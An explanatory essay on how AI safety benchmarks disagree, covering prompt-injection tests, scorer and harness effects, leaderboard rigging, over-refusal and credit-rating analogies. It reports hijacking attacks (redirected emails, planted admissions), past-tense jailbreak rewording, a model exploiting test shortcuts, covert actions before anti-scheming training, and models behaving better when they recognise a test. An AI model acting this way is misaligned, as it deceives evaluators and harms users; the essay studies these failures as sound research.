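All of these contests test whether an agent can be hijacked, which evaluators often report as one property. The same two models were nearly level in *Adaptive Adversaries* but differed widely on another hijacking test. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) reports that planted instructions succeeded against Opus 4.6 in 9.5% to 12.5% of cases, depending on the software around the model, and against GPT-5.4 in 58% or 59%. The attacks in DTap include changing the recipient of a confidential email and inserting damaging admissions into legal filings, so the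 two tests may well be sampling different weaknesses.

Changing only the attack can have a similar effect. *On Task, Off Track* added attacks to AgentDojo that steer an agent towards a wrong result close to the one the user wanted. On the first try, 0.8% of the standard attacks and 13.7% of the new ones succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol. When the attacker had three tries, the success rate of the new attacks rose to 32.4%. A developer that tested only the standard attacks could reasonably have concluded that the problem was solved.

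Psychologists have a method for this kind of problem. In 1959, Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed two checks on whether a test measures what it is named for. Convergent validity means that different tests of the same thing give similar results, so a new anxiety questionnaire should agree with other anxiety questionnaires. Discriminant validity means that tests of different things give less similar results, so the questionnaire should agree less with a vocabulary test.

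In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) applied both checks to 56 benchmarks and 53 models. They grouped the benchmarks by what their makers said they measured, dropped eight for technical reasons, and compared how the rest ranked the models. Benchmarks of the same capability, such as reasoning or knowledge, ranked models in much the same order, but safety benchmarks often did not. The correlation between two benchmarks that supposedly measured the same thing was frequently near zero or negative for refusal, bias and the ability to detect unsafe content.

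They also tested whether one underlying trait per model predicted its individual answers on a pair of benchmarks as well as two separate traits did. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect prediction, using two traits improved the result by an average of 0.012 for capability benchmarks of the same kind and 0.032 for safety benchmarks of the same kind. The gain was largest, at 0.062, for pairs of one refusal benchmark and one over-refusal benchmark, which measures how often models refuse harmless requests. Models that do well on one of these tend to do badly on the other. This disagreement is deliberate, since researchers built over-refusal tests to catch the excessive refusal that refusal tests reward. A developer can raise both scores only by making the model better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, which neither benchmark requires on its own.

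Desai and colleagues point out that their groupings were broad and that "bias" or "refusal" may cover several distinct things. They also left out multi-turn tests, which excludes most tests of agents. Still, the pattern holds separately for models from before and after October 2024, so it is probably not specific to one generation.

The results for discriminant validity were more awkward. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues had reported that many safety scores rise with a model's general capability, so a developer could present capability gains as progress on safety. Desai and colleagues found the same for ethics and bias benchmarks, whose model rankings were closer to those of capability benchmarks than to one another. Scores for privacy and unsafe behaviour were also strongly related to capability, but more capable models scored worse.

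BBQ-accuracy is a bias score that can also reflect reasoning ability. In a typical question, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and must say who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model may answer "John" because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly. Across the models tested, BBQ-accuracy's average correlation with reasoning benchmarks was 0.15 higher than its average correlation with other bias benchmarks. It is often the only bias score in commercial model releases. A developer that improved its model's reasoning could therefore expect a better bias score without having worked on bias, although a correlation across models cannot prove what would happen to any one of them.

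A model can also score as safe because it is incapable. Of the 18 models in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Llama 3.1 8B had the best AgentHarm score but was one of the weakest on a test of scientific knowledge. AgentHarm's main score measures how much of a harmful task the model completes, regardless of whether it refused, so a model that tries and fails gets the same credit as one that declines. Llama 3.1 8B also recognised only 4% of harmless records as harmless on R-Judge. A more capable successor that was equally willing to help criminals would score worse on AgentHarm, and its developer might spend money looking for a flaw in its safety training that the earlier model also had.

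### The scorer

Khan and Hadfield-Menell separated two possible sources of disagreement, the questions and the scorer. They took five benchmarks whose harm categories are all based on AI providers' usage policies, and judged the answers to each benchmark's questions with all five scorers. Thirteen open models each answered every question once, and every scorer judged the same answer, so differences between scorers cannot come from random variation in the models' answers.

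The results for the questions from one benchmark, ForbiddenQuestions, show how much depends on the definition of an unsafe answer:

| Scorer | What counts as unsafe | Share of answers judged unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | Gives some level of answer | 97% |
| StrongREJECT | Doesn't refuse, and is specific and convincing | 45% |
| HarmEval | Raises an ethical concern | 35% |
| HEx-PHI | Rated 4 or 5 out of 5 for complying against policy | 29% |
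| JailbreakBench | Contains specific harmful details | 12% |

StrongREJECT, HarmEval and HEx-PHI all use GPT-4o-mini as the judge model, so differences in their instructions and thresholds must account for most of the gap between them.

Across the whole experiment, a model's unsafe rate had a median standard deviation of 15.5 percentage points when the scorer changed and 9.9 when the questions changed. The scorer mattered more for eight of the 13 models (p = 0.05), and Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the comparison suggestive. All the models were open and had seven to nine billion parameters, far fewer than frontier models. The experiment does establish that changing the scorer can greatly change a result while the model's behaviour stays the same.

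It changed the ranking much less at the extremes. Google's Gemma 2 stayed among the three safest models under every combination, and two models altered to remove their refusals stayed among the four least safe. The middle of the ranking was unstable, with one model adapted for finance moving across nine of the 13 places. A developer with a very safe or very unsafe model would get much the same result from any evaluator, while one with a model in the middle could gain several places by choosing a different test. Frontier developers' models are presumably closer together in safety than these were, which would put more of them in the unstable middle, but nobody has run this experiment on them.

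Agreement also depended on the type of harm. The average correlation between different benchmarks' rankings was 0.84 for fraud but 0.29 for privacy, and it was not much higher for political campaigning and hate. A model's privacy rank on one benchmark predicted its ranks for other harms on that benchmark better than it predicted its privacy rank on another. The scorers disagreed about answers that explain something without quite enabling it, such as an account of how data breaches expose private information. Some scorers penalise any substantive explanation, while others check for usable steps.

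That difference affects what a developer removes from the model's answers. Under JailbreakBench's scorer, the developer could keep the explanation and remove the harmful details. Under HarmEval's, the explanation itself may count against the model. Satisfying both means cutting more, which is likely to make the model do worse on an over-refusal test. None of these scorers measures whether the public is better off with the explanation.

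Safety scores also vary with the answer format. Gringras put the same questions to models in multiple-choice form and as open questions. Measured safety was 4.8 points higher with open questions on BBQ and 19.6 points higher on the sycophancy test. A program read the multiple-choice answers and a judge model scored the open ones, so these differences could come from the format, the scorer or both. He also found that replacing the judge with a simple keyword check for refusals would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of his five exploratory findings.

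Desai and colleagues found the same influence when they compared benchmarks. Two benchmarks tended to rank models alike if both used a judge model to score free-form answers. After accounting for this, the two ranked models no more alike if they were described as measuring the same thing. This weakens the hope that several evaluators will catch one another's mistakes. In the worked example with coaching, the second evaluator helped less if the same trick worked on both, and a shared style of judging could be one reason a trick works on both.

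Even a simple scoring formula can reward the wrong behaviour. R-Judge's headline score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct, so it gives no direct credit for recognising a harmless record. A program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.690, higher than five of the 21 models in *Safety, or Just Capability?*. OpenAI's o3-mini recognised 97% of the harmless records but scored only 0.702. Averaging accuracy on the two kinds of record would give the program 0.5 and o3-mini 0.76 for the same answers.

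### The harness and the budget

An agent needs a harness, which is software around the model that gives it tools, keeps track of earlier steps and retries failed actions. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) argues that the harness can determine whether a capability shows up in a test. On OpenAI's hacking exercises, GPT-5.5 did better with a harness that condensed earlier work to keep the relevant parts available to the model. When the UK's AISI raised the amount of text a model could process in its hacking tests from 10 million to 100 million tokens, results improved by up to 59% and were still improving at the higher limit.

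Whether an evaluator reviews the results by hand can matter just as much. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about 6 hours after METR reviewed the results and excluded successes in which the model had exploited a shortcut in the test.

OpenAI now asks outside evaluators of its models to include at least one run with Codex, its own agent software. OpenAI has a stake in the results, and supplying this software, or harness, gives it some influence over the test. However, a stronger harness tends to make a model look more dangerous, and one would expect a developer to want the opposite. OpenAI limits its advice to tests of capabilities and safeguards, and leaves open how the harness affects tests for misaligned behaviour such as deception.

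On ordinary safety questions, the average effect of the surrounding software may be small. Gringras compared direct use of a model with three harnesses, and two of them changed the overall safety score by less than a point. The third, which splits a question among several copies of the model, lowered it by 7.3 points, largely because it dropped the multiple-choice options along the way. But averages hide a lot here too. On the sycophancy test, this third harness made Opus 4.6 score 16.8 points worse and Llama 4 score 18.8 points better. (Opus 4.6 also helped to build the software for the experiment, and Gringras asks for an independent repeat with a different model in that role.)

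Institutions can get different results from the same test because they build their own harnesses. AgentDojo's own leaderboard lists an attack success rate of 47.7% for GPT-4o, while Inspect Evals got 31.4% with the same type of attack and a stated margin of error of only 1.5 points. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the figures are close, at 7.3% and 8.5%. Inspect Evals uses its own agent software and a fixed version of the tasks, and either could explain the differences. Both versions rank the two models in the same order, so a buyer could use either to choose between them, but a regulator with a 40% limit would pass GPT-4o on the Inspect Evals result and fail it on the leaderboard's. The national institutes' joint exercises offer few such comparisons because only the lead institutes ran the models.

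NIST reports that its AI centre ran AgentDojo with the benchmark's standard attacks and with new, stronger ones it had developed with AISI. The American and British governments have kept the new attacks private. A developer can practise against the public attacks, but it would need more general resistance to do well against the private ones.

Developers' own reports are also hard to compare. VentureBeat's *Anthropic browser agent hijacked 31 percent before safeguards engaged* contrasts two results for attacks that use planted instructions. OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 a robustness score of 0.963, where higher is better, against known attacks on one part of its product. Anthropic tested its browser agent in 129 environments against an attacker that adapted to the model's behaviour, and reported that 31.5% of attempts succeeded before safeguards took effect. Converting OpenAI's score to a 3.7% failure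 rate and comparing it with Anthropic's 31.5% would mostly compare the attackers. If readers do so anyway, Anthropic will look worse for having used a tougher test.

### Disagreement about what is safe

Better measurement would settle many of these disputes, but some evaluators disagree about values or priorities. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 79% reduced safety to the share of cases passed or failed, and only 36 distinguished between degrees of harm. A plain pass rate also treats every kind of failure as equally common.

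Yu and colleagues' alternative multiplies the rate at which a model fails to refuse a type of request by how common such requests are in real use. Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm and 84.8% of those for sexual content, but requests for sexual content were over a hundred times as common. By this formula, the model would answer about one self-harm request in every 90,000 queries and one sexual request in every 110. (Two of the figures that Yu and colleagues print, including the one for sexual content, do not match their formula, so the numbers here are calculated from the formula.) More data on the model would not settle which problem the developer should work on first. An evaluator who cared about frequency would choose sexual content, while one who cared about severity might still choose self-harm, since a single bad answer could contribute to a death.

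Even specialists in the same field may not share a standard. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three psychiatrists used the same instructions and scoring guide to rate 360 chatbot responses to mental health questions on eight factors. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the responses rather than between the raters. Agreement ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, below the common minimum of 0.40. It was lowest on suicide and self-harm, where a bad answer can do the most damage.

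The psychiatrists differed in consistent directions, by as much as 1.69 points on a five-point scale, so carelessness alone doesn't explain their disagreement. Through interviews, the researchers traced the differences to the psychiatrists' training. Stanford University's *Study exposes major flaw in AI mental health safety testing* describes one approach that puts immediate safety first, another that tries to keep the patient engaged and a third that gives more weight to culture. Three raters is a very small sample, and the researchers' later poll of more than 100 psychiatrists at a conference, which also split almost evenly, is informal evidence. Still, psychiatrists argue about these questions in the clinic, so it would be surprising if they agreed when rating a chatbot.

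Kiana Jafari, the study's first author, argues that averaging such ratings steers a model "toward no one's ideal at all". More raters would make the average steadier without making it a good answer. Suppose one psychiatrist gives top marks to a response that sends a suicidal user straight to a crisis line, and another gives top marks to one that keeps the person talking. A model trained on the average might do a little of each, which both psychiatrists could think is worse than the response they preferred.

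A developer in this position has to decide which clinical approach its product should follow in which situations, and another rating would not show it what to improve. The researchers suggest modelling each approach separately, using each where it fits best, and bringing in a person when experts strongly disagree. None of these steps raises a product's score when safety is measured as a single number.

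## Overfitting to one benchmark and to many

When a safety score rises, the developer may have made the model safer or may only have fitted it to the test. An overfitted model does well on familiar examples and worse on new ones, so researchers can look for overfitting by writing a new test of the same thing. Most large studies of this kind concern capability benchmarks, because researchers had been reusing those for years before there were many safety tests.

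### Rebuilding old tests

By 2019, image recognition researchers had relied on the same two test sets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, for almost a decade. Both are collections of labelled pictures, and a model's score is the share it labels correctly. Years of tuning might have fitted the models to quirks of those pictures. To find out, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. For ImageNet, they took photographs from the same website and a similar period, and hired online workers to check them, as the original team had.

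Every model did worse on the new pictures. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, where the loss amounts to about five years of progress. Recht and colleagues split the drop into three parts:

drop = adaptivity gap + distribution gap + sampling error

The adaptivity gap is the advantage models gained from tuning on the old pictures. The distribution gap reflects any difference in difficulty between the old and new pictures. Sampling error comes from chance in which pictures the researchers drew, and with 10,000 pictures it is about one percentage point either way.

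One model's drop cannot separate tuning from difficulty, but a decade of models can. Later models had been through more rounds of tuning on the old pictures, so if tuning were to blame they should have fallen furthest. They tended to fall least. On ImageNet,

new accuracy ≈ 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

so a 10-point lead on the old test became an 11-point lead on the new one. The ranking barely changed either. Recht and colleagues could almost exactly restore the old scores by keeping only the easiest of their candidate pictures, and they conclude that the new test was slightly harder.

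Two test sets are a small sample, so *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) examined 120 contests on Kaggle. Kaggle secretly splits each contest's test set in two. Entrants see their score on the public part after each submission, but their score on the private part, which they see only at the end, decides the winner. In contests scored by accuracy, the two scores nearly always agreed. Even among the top tenth of entries, which had the most opportunity to overfit, the effect of overfitting was typically under one percentage point. Most of the exceptions had obvious flaws, such as a public test set of only 90 examples. Specialists had expected more overfitting, and *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) describes its authors as "deeply surprised" by these findings.

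However, Kaggle's entrants had little reason to overfit, because the prize depended on data they could not see. The contests show that repeated testing causes little accidental overfitting, but not what happens when entrants are rewarded for their score on a test they can take repeatedly. A developer is closer to that situation when it announces a new model with a table of benchmark results.

Language models also carry a risk that these image models did not, because the web text they train on may contain the test. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) introduced GSM1k, a set of new problems written to match GSM8K, a popular public test. Some model families did worse on GSM1k than on GSM8K at almost every size, which suggests partial memorisation, but the leading models of the time showed little sign of it.

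Stable rankings help a buyer choose the best model, but they are less useful for safety, where the failure rate itself matters. The best CIFAR-10 model stayed first on the new test, but its accuracy fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, so its error rate nearly tripled. A safety test with the same pattern would still identify the safest model but would badly understate how often it fails.

### Memorising, practising and choosing

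A developer can let the model memorise test items, train it for the test's format, or choose which result to publish. Each of these can raise the score without improving the property the test is meant to measure.

Memorising is the hardest to rule out from outside, since developers of closed models rarely disclose their training data. It can also happen to developers who try to avoid it. *BAITBENCH* (2026) reviews research showing that filters for exact copies of test items miss paraphrases, and that datasets derived from a benchmark can carry its content into training without matching it word for word. Amin Karbasi, chief AI scientist at Cisco, suggests in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that if everyone scores 95% on a benchmark, companies could be training on it. Their models could also have improved enough that the benchmark is now too easy.

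The effect of practising a test's format is easier to measure. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 56 models on GSM8K, a maths test, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. At equal training compute, models from after November 2023 beat older ones by 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. The researchers then gave every model the same extra practice, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and 600,000 maths problems for GSM8K. The newer models' lead shrank to about half a point on each test, too little to distinguish from zero.

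They also ran the experiment in reverse, using only older models. They gave copies of these models the practice, and the copies scored 9 and 22 points higher than the originals. These leads were similar to those of the newer models, which had therefore probably already received such practice during training.

A further experiment suggests that newer models had become better at taking multiple-choice tests, and that memorised answers were not the main cause of their lead. The ARC and HellaSwag benchmarks normally record which answer a model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question. In that form, newer models had no lead over older ones. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues rewrote the same questions as lettered multiple choice, the newer models pulled ahead by roughly as much as on MMLU.

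Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues regard such practice as acceptable, or at least unavoidable, and it may well make a model more useful. But it weakens the protection that having several evaluators might offer. Practice at multiple choice raises scores on every multiple-choice test, so five evaluators using that format would report the same gain and appear to confirm one another.

Choosing which result to publish requires no training at all. Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, shows users two anonymous answers to their question, asks which is better, and turns the votes into ratings. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that a few developers could enter many private versions of a model and make only the best one public. Meta tested 27 in the run-up to its release of Llama 4. (Many of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they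 disclose this.)

To measure how much private testing helps a developer, they entered two identical copies of a small model. The copies were rated 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model were rated 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. The margins of error were about 20 points either way, so luck could easily explain the gap between the identical copies. But if a developer can discard its lower results, the rating it keeps will tend to be too high. If it entered 27 identical copies, each with a margin of 20 points, it could expect the best of them to score about 20 points too high.

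Real versions also differ in quality, so the winner may be partly better and partly luckier. Singh and colleagues simulated this, but the two gains they report are hard to reconcile. In one passage, testing 10 versions adds about 100 points, and in another, testing 20 adds about 50.

A developer with many models in the Arena also collects many of its users' questions, and these tend to recur. About 7% of the questions from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January. Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small model, increasing the share of Arena conversations in the training data from 0% to 70% across them. The model's win rate against Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of questions taken from the Arena, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, while its MMLU score fell from 66.5% to 65.9%. They see a risk of overfitting in these results, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because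 MMLU tests knowledge, while the Arena tests which answers people prefer. A model could get much better at pleasing users without learning any new facts. A different test of users' preferences would have been a fairer check.

A second evaluator can expose each of these practices, but only with the right kind of test. In the simplest case, where the developer does just one of them, the results would look like this:

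| What the developer does | Same test, run again | New questions, same format | Same property, different format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorises test items | Gain remains | Gain disappears | Gain disappears |
| Practises the format | Gain remains | Gain remains | Gain disappears |
| Publishes the luckiest result | Gain disappears | Gain disappears | Gain disappears |
| Improves the property | Gain remains | Gain remains | Gain remains |

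An evaluator who writes fresh questions in the usual format can detect score gains that come from memorising or luck, but will mistake gains from practice with the format for real improvement. None of these checks helps if the developer can also keep the second evaluator's result private.

### Rigging a leaderboard made of many tests

Many leaderboards combine dozens of tests, which ought to make them harder to target. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) calculated the smallest number of tests each model's developer would have to train on to reach first place on a leaderboard. They assumed that training on a test earns a perfect score on it and changes nothing else.

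The number of tasks a model needs to train on depends heavily on how the leaderboard combines the results. On BIG-Bench Hard, with 24 reasoning tasks and scores for 4,507 models, the median is 13 tasks if the leaderboard ranks models by average score and 22 if it ranks them by mean win rate. A model's mean win rate is the share of other models it matches or beats on each task, averaged across tasks. On MMLU, with 57 subjects and 22 models, the median is 16 subjects for average score and 44.5 for mean win rate.

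An invented example shows why. Suppose the leader scores 70% on each of 24 tasks and another model scores 50%. The second model is 20 points behind on every task, or 480 points in all. Each task its developer trains on adds 50 points, so training on ten tasks is enough to overtake the leader's total. The model then leads by 300 points across those ten tasks and trails by 280 across the other 14.

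Under mean win rate, a model can barely outscore a strong leader on any one task. Suppose the leader beats 99% of models on every task and a second model beats 50%. Training on a task raises the second model's win rate there to about 100%, only one point above the leader's. Leads that small on a few tasks can't offset 49-point deficits on the rest, so the second model's developer has to train on all 24 to overtake the leader.

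Both cases use the same number of tests and differ only in how the results are combined. A regulator that judges by the worst result gets a similar benefit, because a high score on one test can't make up for a failure on another.

The medians make leaderboards look safer than they are, because most models are far from first place and their developers have little reason to cheat to get there. A strong contender needs a smaller gain. On MMLU, three of the 22 models (14%) would each rank first under a plain average if trained on five subjects or fewer. Under mean win rate, only one model (5%) would, and it must be the one already in first place. With so few models, these percentages are rough.

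Gordienko and colleagues point out that their assumptions favour the rigger, since training on leaked questions rarely produces a perfect score and may damage performance elsewhere. But the assumptions also work against the rigger in one respect, because they treat each task as needing separate training, whereas practice at a shared format can raise many scores at once. A developer that needs to improve on 22 tasks might do so with one kind of training.

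They also prove that finding the set of tasks that takes the least effort to train on is NP-hard under mean win rate, so no known method is quick in every case. This difficulty offers little protection in practice, because they solved the problem for both real leaderboards with standard software.

Near-duplicate tests cause a different problem. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) noted in *Re-evaluating Evaluation* that a plain average gives extra weight to whatever a suite tests repeatedly. They proposed Nash averaging, which sets the weights by solving a game between the models and the tasks, so that adding a copy of an existing task doesn't change the models' scores. Without a correction like this, overlapping tests lead developers to put extra effort into whatever the tests share, as in the earlier four-property example.

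### Diversity and stability

The obvious remedy is to combine tests that are as different as possible, but *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) found that more diverse tests make the ranking of models less stable. The paper treats each test as a voter and each model as a candidate, and draws on Kenneth Arrow's theorem that no voting system can meet all of a short list of reasonable conditions. One condition is that the order of two candidates should not depend on whether a third runs.

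Mean win rate fails this demand, as an example of theirs shows. Models A, B and C take nine tests, and then a fourth model, D, joins them:

| Number of tests | Ranking without D | Ranking with D |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C | A, B, D, C |
| 3 | B, C, A | B, D, C, A |
| 2 | C, A, B | C, A, B, D |

Without D, A and B each win 10 of their one-to-one comparisons and tie for first place. D loses to B on all nine tests and to A on six, so adding D puts B ahead of A by 19 wins to 16. (The paper mistakenly prints 17 for A, but this does not affect the order.) Neither A nor B has changed, and they still rank the same way against each other on every test.

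B's developer could cause this by releasing D. So mean win rate is hard to rig by training on the tests, but developers may be able to rig it by entering extra models. HELM, a benchmark suite from Stanford University, initially used mean win rate but based its 2025 capabilities leaderboard on average scores, partly because win rates depend on which models are compared.

Averages have a related weakness. Random errors in a test's answer key move the models' scores on that test closer together, though the scores should stay in the same order. The test then has less influence on the overall average. Similarly, an evaluator with a noisy scorer can count for less in a combined safety score, even though nobody decided that its subject mattered less.

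Zhang and Hardt measured both qualities in 18 existing benchmarks. They measured diversity as one minus Kendall's W, which is 0 when all of a suite's tests rank the models alike. For sensitivity, they looked for the largest change they could cause in the overall ranking without changing the models' relative performance on any test. Rankings changed more in more diverse suites. No suite had a better trade-off between diversity and sensitivity than the straight line between two useless extremes, a suite that repeats a single test and is perfectly stable, and one that ranks models at random.

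Safety benchmarks often agree only weakly, so an overall safety ranking built from them is likely to be unstable. A model may drop three places without having a safety problem to fix. Setting a separate pass mark for each test avoids some of this instability, because other companies' releases cannot change whether a model passes, but it also brings back the incentive to stop improving a model once it passes.

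### Whether competitors become alike

If all developers optimize for the same scores, they might end up with the same strengths and blind spots. In Raman and colleagues' model, this can happen even to companies with different technology. In one numerical example, the same kind of work improves different things for two developers. Because the leaderboard puts 65% of its weight on one capability, each developer puts all its effort into whatever raises that capability, and their AI models end up with almost identical profiles.

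Comparative advantage can keep developers different. In another example, the leaderboard weights two capabilities equally, and each developer works only on its speciality because it is four times as productive at it as at the other capability. Work on a single capability has diminishing returns, so a developer stays specialised only while its advantage outweighs them.

Raman and colleagues analysed the Arena's records from March 2024 to September 2026 and found some of both. The records cover 422 models from 59 organisations, and the analysis uses eight categories such as coding, maths and creative writing. A developer's new model tended to improve most in the categories where its previous one had lagged furthest behind the leader. A gap 10 points larger was associated with 4.8 points more improvement. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the distance between the leader and the tenth-ranked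 model shrank by 53%, and the distance to the fiftieth by 66%.

Some developers kept their specialities. After adjusting for each developer's overall strength and each category's difficulty, Raman and colleagues found that in 29 of 104 pairings of a developer with a category, the developer stayed on the same side of the average in every quarter. Google's and Meta's models were relatively strong in creative writing and long conversations and relatively weak in coding and maths. Such differences grew at first and later shrank, but did not vanish.

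If developers use public scores to find their weak spots, we would expect them to catch up in this way. But new techniques also spread between companies, which would close gaps even without a leaderboard, and Raman and colleagues do not claim that evaluation caused the pattern. Arena ratings also cannot show whether a developer that caught up in maths improved its models at maths in general or only at the maths questions that Arena users ask. The same doubt would apply to a safety index that showed developers steadily catching up.

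### From capability to safety

The replication studies are reassuring mainly because new questions from the same source gave much the same ranking as the old ones. But attackers look for whatever the developer missed, rather than drawing their requests from the same source as the test.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) distinguishes behavioural safety, refusing particular wordings, from structural safety, avoiding the harm however the request is worded. Training can produce a lot of one and little of the other. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (2024), Maksym Andriushchenko and Nicolas Flammarion rewrote harmful requests as questions about the past. Attacks on GPT-4o succeeded for 1% of the direct requests and for 88% when the attacker had 20 tries at rewording each one in the past tense. GPT-5.6 Sol's results on the old and new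 AgentDojo attacks showed a milder version of the same weakness.

Adding more tests of known wordings may not help much. Kaur compared the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench, two widely used tests of refusal, with about 9,000 ordinary user queries. Prompts within the benchmarks resembled one another about three times as much as they resembled the ordinary queries. Kaur's conclusion that the two benchmarks partly duplicate each other has weaker support, since by Kaur's measurements they are about as far from each other as from the ordinary queries.

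Similar prompts also provide less information than the same number of independent prompts. If AdvBench's 520 prompts came in families of 25, with a correlation of 0.1 between results within a family, they would provide as much information as about 153 independent prompts.

Even 520 independent prompts are too few to detect many real safety improvements. Kaur calculates that if a developer halves its model's rate of harmful answers from 1% to 0.5%, AdvBench has only a 23% chance of detecting the change. A reliable comparison, with an 80% chance of detection, would require about 3,700 prompts for each model. The problem is worse for rarer harms. A model that gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 requests has a 59% chance of a perfect result on AdvBench. Capability tests largely avoid this problem because they measure how often a model succeeds at things it does regularly.

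Developers can also raise a model's refusal score by making it refuse more of everything, a shortcut with no close equivalent in capability testing. *OR-Bench* (2025), by Justin Cui and colleagues, tested models on both harmful requests and harmless ones that merely sound harmful. Models that rejected more of the harmful requests also tended to reject more of the harmless ones, with a rank correlation of nearly 0.9, so developers had mostly raised safety scores by making their models less useful.

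Adding an over-refusal test counters blanket refusal, but how well depends on how the scores are combined. A model that refuses everything would score 100% on a refusal test and 0% on an over-refusal test. Its overall score would be 0% if the lowest result counts, 50% if the two are averaged, and 100% if the developer can choose which result to publish. Adding a second refusal test would raise the average to 67%. An index that averages many refusal tests with one over-refusal test would therefore push developers towards models that refuse too much, even if each test is sound.

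Safety training can carry over to new tests. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Bronson Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI trained models to reason about a set of rules against covert action before acting, then tested them on 26 evaluations that differed from the training tasks. OpenAI's o3 took covert actions in 13% of cases before the training and 0.4% after, which is a robust improvement by the usual standard.

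But the trained models also remarked more often in their reasoning that they might be in a test, and models behaved better when they believed this. Schoen and colleagues could not rule out that this belief accounted for part of the improvement. The older replication studies never faced this problem, because an image classifier labels a picture the same way whether or not it is being tested. The problem persists. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that models are learning to recognize when they are being evaluated, which leaves evaluators to guess how they would behave outside tests.

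Fresh questions, new formats and full publication do not solve the problem of models behaving well because they recognise a test. A model that recognises tests in general may do the same on a new one, and several independent evaluators could all report the same misleading result. Checking would require comparing the model's test behaviour with its behaviour in ordinary use, and for closed models the developer usually holds the records of that use.

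## Credit ratings: several raters chosen by the rated

Outsiders can check a credit rating by waiting to see whether the borrower repays, but they don't yet have a similar way to check most AI safety tests. Bond issuers have chosen and paid their own raters since about 1970. Economists therefore have decades of records on what happens when several evaluators judge the same product and its maker chooses which evaluations to buy.

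### How an issuer gets its ratings

A bond is a loan divided into pieces that investors can trade. A rating agency grades the chance that the borrower, called the issuer, will fail to repay, from AAA downwards in steps called notches. Moody's, S&P and Fitch issued 95% of the world's outstanding bond ratings in 2019, according to Bush, in *Dealing with the conflicts of interest of credit rating agencies*. Agencies used to sell their ratings to investors, but investors could photocopy them for people who hadn't paid. The agencies solved this by charging the issuer, who wants everyone to see a good rating and can supply confidential information. US regulators made recognised agencies' ratings more valuable by using them in rules such as those on how much capital a broker must hold.

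Before the 2008 financial crisis, an issuer usually saw the proposed rating before deciding whether to buy it. An issuer who disliked the rating could pay a small fee to break the contract, keep the rating private and try another agency (Griffin, Nickerson and Tang, *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, 2013). Eric Kolchinsky, a former Moody's manager, told the official inquiry into the crisis that he had been able to refuse only one deal. That deal's banker went to another agency and still got the two AAA ratings he wanted.

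Kolchinsky's team rated structured finance deals, in which a bank pools many loans and sells claims on the pool in layers called tranches. Losses fall on the lowest tranche first, so the top tranche can receive an AAA rating even if many of the loans are poor. A collateralised debt obligation (CDO) often repeats the process with a pool of tranches from earlier deals.

Structured finance also changed who the agencies' customers were. Coffee (2011), in *Ratings Reform*, notes that when an agency mainly rated company bonds, no single client accounted for more than 1% of its business. In mortgage securities, six underwriters (the banks that assemble and sell the deals) handled over half the market in 2007, and twelve handled over 80%. Each could credibly threaten to take a lot of business elsewhere. A former Moody's managing director testified that managers there expected to lose their jobs if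 market share fell even slightly.

### Honest raters and inflated ratings

An issuer shops for ratings when it collects several and publishes the most favourable. In a 2009 model, Skreta and Veldkamp showed that shopping can inflate ratings even if every agency is honest. Each agency makes a noisy but unbiased estimate of an asset's value. The issuer publishes the highest estimate, which is likely to be too high, and investors who don't correct for this overpay.

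If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the best of several estimates exceeds the truth on average by:

- 0.56σ for two estimates
- 0.85σ for three
- 1.16σ for five

The same arithmetic explains why a developer that enters many copies of a model in Chatbot Arena and keeps the best result gets too high a rating.

Complexity increases σ. If agencies' estimates for an ordinary company bond have a standard deviation of a quarter of a notch, the highest of three will be about 0.2 notches too high on average. That will rarely change the published grade, so extra ratings aren't worth paying for. If the standard deviation for a complicated security is two notches, the highest of three will be about 1.7 notches too high. Skreta and Veldkamp think this may explain why ratings became inflated only when assets became more complex, even though issuers had been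 paying for ratings since the 1970s.

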